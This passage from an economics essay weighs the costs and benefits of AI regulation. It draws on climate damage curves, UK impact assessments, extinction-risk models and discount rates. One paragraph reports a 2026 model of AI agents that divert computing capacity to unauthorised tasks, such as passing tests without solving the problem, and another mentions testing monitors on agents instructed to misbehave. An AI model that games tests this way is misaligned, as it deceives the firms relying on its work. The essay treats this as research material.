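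That last step looks off by one. The exponents Nordhaus estimated appear to describe the chance of falling below c, which shrinks as c^(k+1), so an estimate of 3 means k is 2. The threshold for η is then 3, the value Weitzman used in 2012, and the fattest tails in Nordhaus's data would put it at about 2.3. His historical evidence therefore supports his case less than he thought, although his objection to the first premise doesn't depend on it.

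Nordhaus was right that the infinite expected loss in Weitzman's theorem comes from its assumptions, and the theorem taken literally is a poor guide to spending. But assuming an upper limit on warming doesn't limit the loss by much. At 12°C, the limit Nordhaus used, the loss is 26% of output with the 2008 DICE damage curve and 99% with Weitzman's.

A 2010 paper by Christopher Costello and colleagues capped the possible warming and found that people should pay remarkably little to avoid climate change. Costello then reran the model for Weitzman with the steep damage curve and Weitzman's assumptions about utility. With warming capped at 18°C, the amount worth paying rose to about 95% of consumption.

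Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun" in climate change, but that economists should keep looking for one elsewhere. His candidates included asteroids, financial meltdowns and "robotic enslavement".

### Are the models worse than nothing?

In 2013 the MIT economist Robert Pindyck argued, more harshly, that models like DICE are close to useless for policy because their damage functions have no basis in theory or data, their discount rates are arbitrary, and they are no help in assessing catastrophe, which matters most. His most serious criticism was that the models make guesses look like knowledge. A figure of $50 a tonne seems more scientific when it comes from a computer model than when it comes from an economist, even if the model contains little more than the economist's opinion.

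John Weyant of Stanford replied in 2017 that the models are useful for working out what follows from a set of assumptions and which assumptions matter most. DICE is good at this because anyone can triple the coefficient in its damage function and see the effect, and Weitzman needed that function to make his criticism. But Weyant's defence covers only conditional results, so it doesn't justify publishing one number without the assumptions behind it.

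Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, who had both worked on economic policy in the Obama administration, defended the official use of the models in the same year. They accepted that the damage functions needed much more research, but argued that regulators need a value for carbon and that a documented method others can criticise and update is a reasonable way to set it. A federal appeals court had already made a similar point when it ruled against fuel-economy standards that gave no value to reducing carbon emissions, because the right value was uncertain but certainly not zero.

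Pindyck instead asked experts directly about the chance of a very large loss of GDP and the emissions cuts needed to avoid it. His 2019 survey gave a social cost of carbon of $200 a tonne or more, or $80 to $100 when he dropped outliers and kept only the experts who were confident in their answers. This method avoids an invented curve, but its result still varies by a factor of two or more depending on which experts are included. On balance, Pindyck was right that the curves were invented, and Metcalf and Stock were right that a number is needed. The two positions are compatible if the published number comes with a range that reflects how little anyone knows about the worst outcomes.

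### Estimates from weather and growth data

Economists have since tried to measure damages by comparing countries' growth in warmer and cooler years. Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel did this for 166 countries in 2015 and estimated that unchecked warming would leave average world income about 23% lower in 2100 than it would otherwise be. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* put a curve based on this kind of evidence into the 2013 version of DICE and found that the Paris target was the best policy.

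These estimates depend heavily on whether a hot year lowers the level of output or its growth rate. If warming lowers each year's output by 0.25%, output in 80 years is 0.25% lower, but if it lowers annual growth by 0.25 percentage points, output is about 18% lower by then. Fifty years of noisy data can't easily show which is right. Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton tested 800 versions of the statistical model in 2021. Among those that predicted best, the plausible range for 2100 ran from a loss of 84% of world GDP to a gain of 359%. Versions in which temperature affects only the level of output gave losses of 1% to 3%, much like the older damage functions.

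Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig raised the upper end further by using global temperature instead of each country's own, arguing that it is more closely linked to extreme weather. Their first version, in 2024, estimated that one extra degree would reduce world GDP by 12% and put the social cost of carbon at about $1,050 a tonne. A later version raised these to more than 20% and more than $1,200. In DICE-2023, one more degree beyond the 1.25°C reached by 2020 reduces output by about 1.2%. Bilal and Känzig's evidence comes from natural swings in global temperature of a few tenths of a degree, so they too extrapolate far beyond their data. *Nature* retracted another widely quoted high estimate, by Maximilian Kotz and others, after critics found problems in its data.

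Adding one missing kind of harm can matter as much as changing the shape of the damage curve. *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) added deaths caused by heat to DICE-2016 and kept the rest of the model, including its discount rate, unchanged. This raised the social cost of carbon from $37 to $258 a tonne.

### What happened to the official American figure

The US government's first common estimate of the social cost of CO2, in 2010, was $21 a tonne, an average from DICE and two similar models. Model updates and inflation adjustments had raised it to $51 by 2021. In 2022, Rennert and colleagues estimated $185, with a range of $44 to $413, in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*. EPA adopted $190 in December 2023. EPA replaced the three old models with three new sets of damage estimates, two built up from studies of particular kinds of harm, such as deaths and crop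 losses, and one based on Howard and Sterner's survey.

Better damage estimates explain only part of the rise, because EPA also lowered the discount rate from 3% to 2%. DICE-2023 gives a rough idea of the split. At the old official rate of 3%, its social cost of carbon is $87 a tonne, about 1.7 times the $51. Lowering the rate to 2% doubles it to $176. The factor of 1.7 reflects changes to the climate and growth modules as well as to damages.

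Barrage and Nordhaus were surprised by how closely the recent estimates agree once they use the same discount rate. This agreement is evidence about moderate warming, but weaker evidence about total damage, because the new damage estimates still leave out many kinds of harm and none includes anything like Weitzman's steep term.

The next administration dropped the official figure. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that disbanded the group of agencies behind the earlier values, withdrew its work, and criticised the figure as, among other things, poorly grounded in science. In May the White House budget office told agencies to leave the social cost of carbon out of their analyses unless a law required it. In February 2026 EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for its limits on emissions from cars.

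Uncertainty about the harm from carbon can't justify leaving it out, because that amounts to valuing it at zero. The central estimates in this section range from $18 to more than $1,200. Pindyck thought the models were close to useless but still supported a carbon tax.

### When the shape of the curve matters

The choice between the two curves hardly matters for a hazard that stays mild. In Weitzman's test, if greenhouse gases settle at 450 parts per million instead of 750, even the steep curve justifies giving up only 0.05% of consumption, because temperatures above 6°C become very unlikely. An analyst valuing a rule against a familiar and limited harm can therefore fit a simple curve to past cases and focus on improving the data.

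Past cases can't determine the damage curve for a rule meant to prevent something much worse than anything on record. A modeller can still use them to rule out curves that fit badly, then run at least two that fit equally well but diverge beyond the data, as Weitzman did. It also helps to report how much of the estimated benefit comes from outside the range of the evidence. In the example with a 10% chance of 6°C, that share is 30% with one curve and 66% with the other. An estimate of AI harms fitted to today's frauds and faulty decisions would have the same weakness if an analyst used it to value preventing a catastrophe.

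## Valuing the harm an AI rule prevents

Analysts have some evidence about the size of ordinary AI harms, such as discrimination and fraud, because these already happen. For a catastrophe, they have a standard value of life and expert opinion about how likely one is. In both cases, they have the least evidence about the share of the harm that a rule would remove.

### Ordinary harms in the British assessments

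GDP models capture ordinary harms poorly because GDP and welfare can diverge if growth brings social harm, as Le Quesne and colleagues point out. An analyst has to value the harms separately. In 2022, when the British government was considering new AI rules, it commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to look for such values.

Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) contains one worked estimate of prevented harm, for discrimination at work. It starts from a 2018 study by the Centre for Economics and Business Research, which put the cost of workplace discrimination to the British economy at £127 billion. Frontier then supposed that AI causes 1% of this discrimination and that regulation would prevent 10% of AI's part:

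£127 billion × 1% × 10% = £127 million

Frontier calculates a benefit of about £100 million by assuming that AI causes 1% of discrimination and that regulation would prevent 10% of that. It gives no source for either percentage, and it concludes that nobody can yet estimate how much harm regulation would prevent. If the percentages were 5% and 30%, the benefit would be £1.9 billion. If they were 0.5% and 5%, it would be £32 million.

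The 1% figure also does not account for the baseline. Software that screens job applicants often replaces recruiters who discriminate too, so the harm to count is only the difference between the two. Some systems could discriminate less than the recruiters they replace, and a rule that drives those systems off the market would increase discrimination.

The government repeated the £100 million as a case study but left it out of its totals. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), the only benefit with a money value is extra demand for AI products, on the theory that regulation makes people trust them more. The department estimates that its preferred option, in which existing regulators apply common principles, would bring £36 million in benefits over ten years and cost £387 million. It estimates that the strictest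 option, a central regulator with rules like the EU's AI Act, would bring £57 million in benefits and cost £7.6 billion. The department rates each option's reduction in harm to consumers only as low, medium or high.

Adding the £127 million could turn the preferred option's net cost into a net benefit. The department could not tell what period the figure covers, because the 2018 study was no longer online. If the £127 million is a one-off gain, the option still has a net cost of about £224 million. If the gain recurs every year for ten years, it is worth about £1.06 billion at the department's 3.5% discount rate, and the option has a net benefit of about £700 million.

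To break even, the preferred option needs to prevent about £42 million of harm a year, and the central regulator about £900 million. If AI causes 1% of the £127 billion of yearly harm, the central regulator would have to prevent 71% of AI's share, which is implausible. If AI causes 10%, the regulator would have to prevent 7% of AI's share.

The benefit the department counted has weaker support than the one it left out. It assumed that the preferred option would raise trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It multiplied this by 40%, the share of perceived risk that AI rules could affect, and by 0.12, the effect of perceived risk on people's intention to buy, which comes from a study of online shopping. The result, 0.0024, is a change in a survey score, but the department treated it as a 0.24% rise in the AI industry's revenue. That gave an estimated £2.7 million of extra profit in 2023.

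The department published a confidence rating for each input. It gave its lowest rating, red, to both the trust effect and the 0.12 figure, and wrote "No evidence to support this estimate" beside several of its assumptions about how many firms would act and what they would pay.

Values for other ordinary harms have similar gaps:

- **Individual cases of discrimination.** British tribunals award £900 to £8,600 for injured feelings in minor cases and £25,700 to £42,900 in serious ones, on top of any financial loss. An analyst could multiply these sums by the number of cases a rule would prevent, but nobody has that number.
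- **Online abuse and false news.** Frontier cites a study that put the cost of online harassment in Australia at about £2.1 billion, and another that put the worldwide cost of fake news at $78 billion. Both totals include harm that has nothing to do with AI.
- **Privacy.** Frontier gives no value, because it thinks data-protection law is a better tool for this than AI rules.
- **Fraud and security breaches.** Frontier mentions digital fraud but doesn't value it. These should be the easiest harms to price, since victims lose countable sums of money. The analyst still needs to know how much of the loss AI causes and how much a rule would stop.

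Frontier's macroeconomic figure needs checking before anyone reuses it. Frontier cites an OECD estimate that reducing discrimination in social institutions could add 0.03 to 0.6 percentage points a year to world growth, and converts this to £7 billion to £132 billion for Britain. Britain's economy is about £2.2 trillion, so one year of that extra growth is worth £0.7 billion to £13 billion. The £7 billion to £132 billion range makes sense only if the growth builds up over ten years, which Frontier does not mention.

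Official practice has changed little since then. The UK government's *Data Use and Access Act Enactment Impact Assessment* describes in words the costs for which it lacks evidence. These include the effect on people's trust, although trust was the only benefit given a monetary value in 2023.

### How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

At the other extreme, AI might kill everyone. Charles Jones weighs this risk against growth in his models. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that AI raises consumption growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use, then works out how long people should keep using it.

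Another year of use makes everyone 10% richer for good, but it also puts every future year of life at risk. Comparing the two requires the value of a year of life, v, measured in years of consumption. A $10 million value of life spread over 40 remaining years is $250,000 a year. That is about six times the average American's yearly consumption, so v is about 6 today. Continuing is worthwhile as long as:

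yearly risk × v < yearly growth

With a 1% risk and 10% growth, people should continue using AI until v reaches 10. v rises over time because, as people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and an extra year of life matters more. How fast v rises depends on η, the curvature of utility, which Jones writes as γ.

If η is 1 (logarithmic utility), v rises with the logarithm of consumption. For v to go from 6 to 10, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of extinction over 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If η is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today, and it reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher. People should stop after 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If η is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, with a risk of 2%.

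Jones calls the yearly risks he uses "completely made up", and the results depend heavily on them. At a 2% yearly risk, people should not start at all, whatever the value of η, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%. At 1.5%, the logarithmic planner stops after less than seven years and accepts a total risk of about 10%, compared with 33% at 1%.

Jones's other model avoids this input by treating extinction as a single gamble at the start. It asks for the largest one-time risk worth taking to raise growth from 2% to 10% for ever. If η is 2, the welfare from a year of consumption c is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Jones discounts future welfare by 1% a year and adds a 1% yearly death rate, which gives 2% in all. Total welfare is then:

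Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

With AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival times 341.7 exceeds 325, so the largest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise total welfare only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1%. If η is 3, the limits are 1.9% for 10% growth and 2.6% for infinite consumption. A planner with near-logarithmic utility accepts a 35% risk for 10% growth. *A.I. & Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), a set of slides for a lobbying association, summarises the result for an η of 2 or 3 as "2% or less", which matches the 2023 figures only for an η of 3.

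The acceptable risk is also lower when the assumed growth is lower. If AI raises growth to 3% instead of 10%, the same formula with an η of 2 gives a limit of 1.5%.

Medical progress changes the acceptable risk far more than income does. Jones considers an AI that also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable risk rises to 29% if η is 2 and 26.5% if it is 3. Welfare approaches a ceiling as income rises but keeps growing with extra years of life, and people lose the same thing whether they die of cancer or in an AI disaster. The lower death rate reduces the discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of welfare worth a third more. Someone could therefore lose a quarter of that larger total and be no worse off, which accounts for most of the 26.5%.

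Halving the death rate is also an assumption. If AI cut it by only a tenth, the highest acceptable risk would be about 10% for an η of 2 and 7% for an η of 3. Jones adds that his planner treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only raises income, but raises it above 90% if AI also halves the death rate.

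A rule that delays powerful AI may prevent deaths in a disaster, but it also delays any cures AI would have produced. An estimate that includes the deaths prevented also has to include any deaths that result from the delay in cures.

### From a value of life to a yearly budget

Most AI rules would reduce a risk rather than stop AI. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, takes AI's development as given and first estimates the value of avoiding a 1% risk of death. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, this is roughly 5% to 10% of income a year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

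The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk for certain. Jones's full model allows for spending that removes only part of it:

Remaining risk = p × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^Y]

Here p is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and Y is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The parameter ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones sets p at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half. With an η of 2 and a disaster that would come after ten years, he finds the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year.

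That result looks wrong given his own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and, by the formula, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 a person. Even removing the full half a percentage point of risk that can be removed would be worth only $50,000.

The problem appears to be that Jones's equation counts ten years of risk reduction as the benefit of the spending, but only one year of lost consumption as its cost. The equation reproduces his published results for periods of 5, 10 and 20 years, so he does seem to have calculated them this way. The right-hand column of the table shows the solutions to the same equation when every year's cost is counted.

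| Inputs | Jones's best yearly spending | With every year's cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Life worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% | 0 |
| Disaster after 5 years instead of 10 | 16.9% | 0 |
| Disaster after 20 years | 10.2% | 0 |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% | 4.9% |

The last row adds a future population as large as today's and counts each of those lives as worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. In the corrected baseline, the first dollar spent buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so no spending is worthwhile. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. In the corrected model, optimal spending is about 8% of GDP a year at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk, the same share that Jones reported for a 1% risk.

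Jones also solved the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. He let the risk vary from 0% to 2%, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million and the period from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. The average rose to 18.4% with some weight on future generations, and to 20.7% when the risk could be as high as 10%.

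These results have the same units problem. If every year's cost were counted, only about 15% of the runs in the main simulation would call for any spending, compared with 67% in Jones's version. The 65% is the share of input combinations, drawn from ranges Jones chose, for which spending 1% of GDP is justified, not the probability that it is justified. Jones's March 2025 version is worded more cautiously but uses the same equation.

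Jones claims more modestly in his slides that spending $100 billion a year is easy to justify. Removing a 1% risk for 340 million Americans is worth about $34 trillion, so $1 trillion over ten years pays off if it removes 3% of that risk. With Jones's baseline inputs, his formula implies that $1 trillion would remove only about 1.1%. But the formula rests on a guess about what a whole year's GDP would buy, and cheap measures could easily reduce more risk per dollar than the average for such a large programme. Jones acknowledges in the slides that the simple break-even calculation ignores how effective the spending would be.

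The same $34 trillion gives break-even values for a rule that slows AI down. A one-year delay costs $450 billion in total if AI would have added 1.5% to American GDP, and $6 trillion if it would have added 20%. Counting only American lives and ignoring discounting, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.013 percentage points in the first case and 0.18 points in the second. Both thresholds are small, but the risk itself is probably much lower if AI adds only 1.5% than if it adds 20%.

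### Learning, delay and AI agents that divert resources

Jones's models leave out what people learn while they wait. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2023) models how quickly to adopt a risky technology when its dangers become clearer over time, and finds that adoption should be gradual at first and then speed up. If the damage is proportional to the productivity gain, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt more slowly. The published version limits this result to cases where the damage is also large.

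An example with invented numbers shows how waiting can increase expected value. Suppose a technology is worth $1 trillion if it is safe, but there is a 2% chance that it causes an irreversible $30 trillion loss and provides no benefit. Adopting it now has an expected value of $380 billion. Suppose waiting a year reduces the benefit by 5% but lets people learn for certain whether the technology is safe. Waiting then has an expected value of $931 billion, because people adopt the technology only if it is safe. If they learn nothing during the year, waiting lowers the expected value by $49 billion.

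The value of a delay depends on how regulators learn about harms. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that if harms become visible only through real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals them sooner. A rule that requires tests before release can reveal harms without adoption, while a general pause with no research programme is closer to the case Gans describes. An estimate that assigns both the same benefit per month of delay omits the main difference between them.

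Models also differ on whether slower growth is safer at all. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that people may live in a "time of perils", rich enough to create dangerous technology but not to spend enough on safety. Faster growth could then be safer because it shortens this period. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, compares scenarios with different growth paths and different chances of catastrophe ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity), so that the growth and danger in each scenario are consistent with each other.

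The newest of these models, in Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Bank for International Settlements, 2026), describes a less extreme failure. Firms use AI agents that spend some of their computing capacity on unauthorised tasks, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The more capacity the agents divert, the higher the chance of a loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output.

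In this model, when agents divert capacity, firms want fewer workers to go with the remaining useful AI, so wages fall. Lower wages make useful AI work more profitable, and since the agents' objective includes profit, they divert less. But a higher chance of a common loss reduces the expected profit from useful work without reducing the agents' reward for diversion, so they divert more. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

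The benefit of a rule may not be proportional to its strictness. In Pinter's model with one sector, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity can raise welfare. In an example with two sectors, a small charge on AI capacity raises or lowers welfare depending on which sector it falls on. Requiring firms to spend more on checking their agents doesn't necessarily help, because wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. Shifting money from AI capacity to checking can help.

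Pinter got the numbers for the one-sector model by asking leading AI models for plausible values. Their central answers imply a single outcome with fairly little diversion, and common risk adds little to it. This method has the same weakness as Rinehart's use of chatbots to estimate compliance hours, and it is further complicated because the answers concern the behaviour of AI systems themselves. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory and says measuring misalignment properly would need careful statistical work.

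### Using expert probabilities

The best-supported input to the catastrophe estimates is the value of a life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Even this input is less reliable here, because Jones applies it to a risk so large that the payment to avoid it exceeds a year's income. The probability of catastrophe comes from expert opinion. Jones cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 AI researchers, in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the average was above 10%.

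The argument for using such answers is that no past cases are available and few of the people best placed to judge think the risk is zero. Critics can also replace an explicit probability with their own, which they can't do with a claim that the risks are serious.

The argument against using these estimates is that no forecast of human extinction has ever been checked against outcomes, so forecasters can't learn from their mistakes as weather forecasters do. The median doubled with the wording of the question, and an average well above the median suggests that a minority gave very high answers. When each percentage point of risk is valued at $34 trillion, more than a year of American GDP, using a different expert's estimate can change whether almost any rule appears worthwhile.

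Jones's 1% deserves the same scrutiny as the Common Sense Institute's 1% for Colorado. Both are round numbers that the modeller described as conservative, and neither measures the thing it stands for. Jones is more open about this, since he varies the figure, publishes the ranges and identifies when the answer is zero. But his main range stops at 2%, below the median answer in the survey he cites. He also describes the 1% as a risk over two decades in one place and over one decade in another, and the shorter period doubles the yearly risk.

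On balance, these estimates should include expert probabilities as a range, next to the break-even probability. If a rule's benefits exceed its costs even at a risk of 0.1%, the dispute between 1% and 10% doesn't change whether the rule is worthwhile. If that is true only above 5%, readers should know that the result depends on accepting the estimates of the more worried half of the profession.

Even with an accurate probability, an analyst would still have to estimate how much of the risk a particular rule removes. Frontier's 10% and Jones's two halves are guesses, and the surveys cover the size of the danger, not what reduces it. Counting the whole risk as a rule's benefit overstates the benefit, just as CCIA overstated the cost of state laws by counting all of AI's growth as lost to them. If experts put the risk at 5% and a reporting requirement removes a hundredth of it, the benefit is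 0.05 percentage points, or $1.7 trillion by Jones's method. If the requirement removes a ten-thousandth, the benefit is $17 billion.

Better evidence on a rule's effectiveness is easier to get for ordinary harms, such as hiring discrimination. Researchers could run matched job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or ethnicity through screening software, and compare the gap in rejections before and after the rule takes effect. The British department planned a similar experiment in 2023 on how ranking algorithms affect online shoppers' choices.

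For catastrophic risks, an analyst could ask experts to estimate the probability of a catastrophe with and without a specific rule, and to explain the difference. Parts of that explanation are testable. For example, if a rule requires developers to monitor AI agents, researchers can measure how often the monitoring catches an agent that they have instructed to misbehave. The catch rate would not show how much the rule reduces extinction risk, but it would at least rule out the most optimistic assumptions about the rule's effect.

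## Choosing a discount rate

A loss of $1 trillion fifty years from now is worth about $372 billion today at a discount rate of 2%, $228 billion at 3% and $34 billion at 7%. The US government has told its agencies to use each of these rates at some point since 2020.

The discount rate is also hard to choose for estimates of AI rules because the appropriate rate depends on how fast the economy grows, and AI forecasts differ more on growth than on almost anything else.

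### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually start from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who worked on optimal saving in 1928. It compares the welfare added by a dollar today with the welfare added by a dollar t years from now.

An extra dollar adds C^(−η) to the welfare of someone who consumes C, where η is the curvature of utility. If consumption per person grows at a rate g, people in year t consume e^(gt) times as much as people today, so an extra dollar adds only e^(−ηgt) times as much welfare. Society may also count that welfare for less merely because it comes later, at the pure rate of time preference δ, which multiplies it by e^(−δt). Together:

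Value today of $1 in year t = e^(−δt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

Discounting at a constant rate r gives the same result if

r = δ + ηg

The term ηg is the wealth effect. If η is 2 and people become twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to them. The discount rate can therefore be well above zero even for someone who thinks future people matter as much as present ones.

### Stern, Nordhaus and the price of carbon

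The Stern Review used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1, and growth in consumption per person of 1.3% a year, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus's 2008 model used a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2, which gives 5.5% if growth is 2%. A $1 trillion loss in a hundred years is worth $249 billion today at Stern's rate and $4.7 billion at Nordhaus's.

Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, tested how much of the disagreement came from discounting by running his DICE model three times and changing only δ and η.

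| Run | δ | η | Best carbon price in 2005, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's standard inputs | 3%, falling slowly to about 1% | 1 | $17.12 |
| Stern's inputs | 0.1% | 1 | $159 |
| Stern's δ with a higher η | 0.1% | 2.25 | $19.55 |

Stern's discounting inputs raised the carbon price ninefold. The Stern Review's figure was about twice that higher price, at $311 per ton of carbon (dividing by 3.67 gives the price per ton of carbon dioxide). Discounting therefore explains most of the gap between the two economists, and other differences in the models explain the rest.

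In the third run, Nordhaus kept Stern's δ and raised η until the model again matched actual saving and returns on capital, and the carbon price fell almost to where it started. Many pairs of δ and η fit the same data. If capital earns 5% and consumption grows by 2%, a δ of 3% with an η of 1 fits, and so does a δ of zero with an η of 2.5. Stern's pair does not fit, and in Nordhaus's model it nearly doubled the world's saving rate, which would have cut consumption by about 14%, or $6 trillion a year.

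"Social discount rate" means δ in Nordhaus's paper but r in most official guidance, so readers need to check which rate a writer means.

### Ethics and market returns

The ethical argument for a low δ is that people's welfare should not count for less because they were born later. Stern accepted only one reason for a δ above zero, the chance that humanity will not survive to enjoy the benefits. His δ of 0.1% a year implies about a 10% chance of extinction per century.

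Nordhaus replied that giving all generations equal weight is only one defensible ethical position. Each generation might instead owe the next at least as much total capital as it inherited, or society might owe most to its poorest generation, which is probably the present one. He also illustrated the effect of near-zero discounting with a hypothetical climate effect that would reduce output by 0.01% from the year 2200 onwards. By his calculation, Stern's inputs would justify paying 15% of a year's world consumption now, about $7 trillion, to prevent that loss, and about $1 trillion to prevent even a 10% chance of it.

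The argument for using market returns as the discount rate is that if money can earn 5% elsewhere, a project that returns 1.4% leaves later generations poorer than they need be. This opportunity-cost argument is good for rules whose effects arrive within twenty or thirty years and whose costs displace ordinary investment. It is weaker over a century, because few assets last that long and nobody can guarantee that the generations in between will leave the money invested. It fails for extinction, because no investment can compensate people who do not exist.

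The ethical argument is about δ and the market argument is about r, so an analyst can accept both by choosing a high enough η. But an η of 2.5 implies that an extra dollar is worth more than 300 times as much to someone with a tenth of the income, and no government sets its taxes or foreign aid on that basis.

### Why uncertainty lowers the rate over time

An analyst who can't decide between two rates should average the present values they produce, not the rates. Suppose the right rate is either 1% or 7%, with even odds. A $1 trillion loss in a hundred years has a present value of $370 billion at 1% and about $1 billion at 7%. The average is $185 billion, the same as a single rate of 1.7% would give. Discounting at 4%, the average of the two rates, would give only $20 billion.

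The equivalent single rate falls as the horizon lengthens. It is 3.5% for a loss in ten years, 2.3% in fifty and 1.3% in two hundred, because the 7% case contributes less and less to the average. Weitzman made this argument in 1998, and several governments have since adopted rates that decline over time. The argument depends on the uncertainty being persistent. If the rate jumped between 1% and 7% at random every year, the two would largely average out and the effect would almost disappear.

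### The experts' rates and the official ones

Specialists disagree less than the Stern-Nordhaus dispute suggests. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, asked more than 200 academics who had published on discounting what rate to apply to public projects lasting more than a century. The median answer was 2% and the mean 2.3%. Answers ranged from 0% to 10%, but 92% of the experts were comfortable with a rate somewhere between 1% and 3%, and over three-quarters found 2% acceptable.

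The experts agreed much less about the reasons for their recommended rates. The most common value for δ was zero, the median 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. Most experts recommended a rate that differed from what their own δ, η and growth forecast implied under the Ramsey rule, often because they wanted to allow for uncertainty or for things that markets don't price. The survey asked for a risk-free rate, which applies to sums already adjusted for risk. The experts weren't asked what rate to use for an unadjusted best guess, so their answers don't support discounting one at 2%.

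US guidance has based discount rates on market returns. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 directed agencies to report results at 3%, based on the return savers get on government bonds, and at 7%, based on the pre-tax return on private capital. The 2023 version replaced both with 2%. The White House budget office (OMB 2023) got that figure by averaging thirty years of inflation-adjusted yields on ten-year Treasury debt, which came to 1.7%, and adding 0.3 percentage points to switch to a different measure of inflation. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that the office also set a schedule of rates that starts at 2% for effects up to 2079 and gradually falls to 1.1%.

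*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the 2% rate applied to newly proposed rules only from March 2024. The 2003 guidance returned less than a year later, with its rates of 3% and 7%. That guidance also allows an extra test at a lower rate when a rule affects later generations. In April 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 version of the companion guidance on federal programmes, which has a standard rate of 7%.

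The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) still publishes new, lower rates every year for comparing the costs of leasing and buying. OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) rules out using them in regulatory analysis, though analysts sometimes mistake them for general guidance.

The changes to the discount rates that agencies use had nothing to do with AI, but they would have a large effect on the estimated costs and benefits of an AI rule. In mid-2024, an agency proposing a rule would have valued a $1 trillion loss fifty years away at $372 billion, using a 2 percent rate. It would now report two values, $228 billion at 3 percent and $34 billion at 7 percent.

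### What faster growth does to the rate

All of these rates assume that people get richer at roughly the pace they have in the past. With a δ of 1% and an η of 2, growth of 1.5% a year gives a discount rate of 4%. Growth of 10%, the kind that some AI scenarios include, gives 21%. A $1 trillion loss in twenty years is then worth $22 billion today instead of $456 billion. (The Ramsey rule is exact only for continuous compounding. With yearly compounding, the rate at 10% growth is 22.2% and the loss is worth $18 billion.)

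An analyst who assumes explosive growth and discounts at the official 3% would value the same loss at $554 billion, about 25 times as much. The official rate comes from bond yields, which reflect what investors expect, and investors don't appear to expect explosive growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish showed in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that standard theory predicts higher interest rates if people expect AI either to speed up growth or to kill them, since both beliefs weaken the reason to save. In March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

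The discount rate also depends on how long the growth lasts. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the New York Fed, distinguishes a one-time rise in the level of output, which raises interest rates only during the transition, from a lasting acceleration in growth, which raises them permanently. Penn Wharton's gain of 1.5% over ten years adds 0.15 percentage points a year to growth, so with an η of 2 it raises the discount rate by only 0.3 points for a decade. If growth runs at 10% for ten years and then returns to 1.5%, the $1 trillion loss in year 20 is worth about $100 billion today. The analyst therefore needs a path of yearly rates computed from the baseline instead of a single rate.

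Fast growth also produces different discount rates from pairs of δ and η that give the same rate today. A δ of 3% with an η of 1 and a δ of zero with an η of 2.5 both give 5% when growth is 2%, so data from ordinary times cannot settle which pair is right. At 10% growth they give 13% and 25%, and the $1 trillion loss in twenty years is worth $87 billion or $12 billion today.

### Uncertain growth

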